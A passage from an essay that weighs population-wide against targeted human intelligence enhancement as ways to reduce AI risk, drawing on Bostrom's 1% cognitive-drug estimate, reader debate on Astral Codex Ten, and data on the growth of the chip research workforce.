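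The prospect of enhancement might even have the opposite effect. *HIA and X-risk part 2* raises the possibility that AI developers would hurry, for fear that enhanced people would later replace them or stop their work. Both effects are guesses. To the extent that abundance reduces the danger, it favours the population-wide plan, since 100 people can't make a society rich. A project to raise a team of geniuses who will take over the problem is also more likely to alarm the developers.

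### Benefits from people in other careers

Most enhanced people would work neither on alignment nor on AI capabilities. Under the population-wide plan, they far outnumber the people above the threshold, because all 360,000 children in a birth year gain something. Even a tiny average effect on the danger from AI could therefore decide whether the plan does good or harm. With a harm of 0.1, the 5-point plan has a net effect of about −0.9 per birth year. To cancel that loss, each enhanced child would have to do about 1/400,000 as much good as an alignment researcher. An equally small average harm, for example from people who design computer chips or invest in AI companies, would double the loss.

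Enhanced people who choose other work might help most directly by improving government, which *If Anyone Builds It* counts among the benefits of enhancement. Benson-Tilsen's account of regulation suggests otherwise, since he thinks it depends mainly on explanation and time. They may both be right about different parts of the work. The targeted plan is better suited to technical puzzles that a few exceptional people might solve, such as how to verify that no country is secretly training a dangerous AI. Getting parliaments to ratify the treaty favours the population-wide plan, because it takes thousands of competent officials and a public that understands the reasons.

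No study connects a gain in IQ to better treaties, and officials born in 2027 will seldom lead a delegation before the 2070s. AI companies also recruit people with these skills. Hashim reports that OpenAI hired a former White House adviser on AI, and warns that the experts best placed to keep the companies honest may end up working for them.

For science, the best-known estimate comes from Bostrom's *Three Ways to Advance Science* (2008), a short talk for *Nature*'s podcast. He imagined a safe, cheap drug that improved everyone's mental performance by 1%. No single user would notice much, but if all of the world's ten million scientists took it, science would speed up by roughly as much as if 100,000 more scientists had joined. He said that even Einstein or Darwin could not contribute that much, and added that engineers, accountants and politicians would think better too. The careers advice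 organisation 80,000 Hours reprinted the talk as *3 Ways to Advance Science* (2012). The reprint has "at least" in place of "roughly", with a note that the true effect was probably much greater.

The calculation treats research as a sum of small contributions. Readers of the blog Astral Codex Ten have argued about whether research works that way. One, who had worked in science since the 1980s, wrote that there are far more scientists than ever and no more great discoveries. He thought science advances in rare leaps and universities already find most of the people capable of making them, so adding more people no longer helps. Another reader answered that 100,000 scientists can be a small fraction of the total and still do an enormous amount of good.

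The history of computer chips shows how small the fraction is. According to Slate Star Codex's *Is Science Slowing Down?* (2018), a group of economists found that 18 times as many people were working on transistors as in 1971, while the number of transistors on a chip kept growing at 35% a year. If the workforce grew steadily over those 47 years, it needed a little over 6% more people each year to keep progress constant. A single increase of 1% would cover about two months of that growth. A small gain in everyone's ability would therefore not transform research, though this doesn't refute Bostrom, who compared his drug with the work of one scientist.

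Applied to the two plans, his calculation favours the population-wide one. In rich countries about 20 in 1,000 children become researchers, so 360,000 enhanced children would include about 7,200. If 5 extra IQ points made each of them 5% more productive, which nobody has measured, together they would add the equivalent of 360 scientists per birth year. If a quarter of the foundation's 100 children became scientists, each would have to contribute the work of about 14 ordinary scientists to match that. Anyone who believes that progress comes from rare leaps would find that quite possible and prefer the targeted plan.

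But Bostrom was calculating the drug's effect on the speed of science, not on the safety of AI. His ten million scientists include the people who work on AI capabilities, and they would take the drug too. Faster medical progress is good for patients whatever happens with AI, and parents and health services may well pay for enhancement for that reason alone. Enhancement reduces the danger from AI only if the faster progress makes people feel less need for superhuman machines, or if enhancement improves alignment and government proportionally more than it speeds up AI development.
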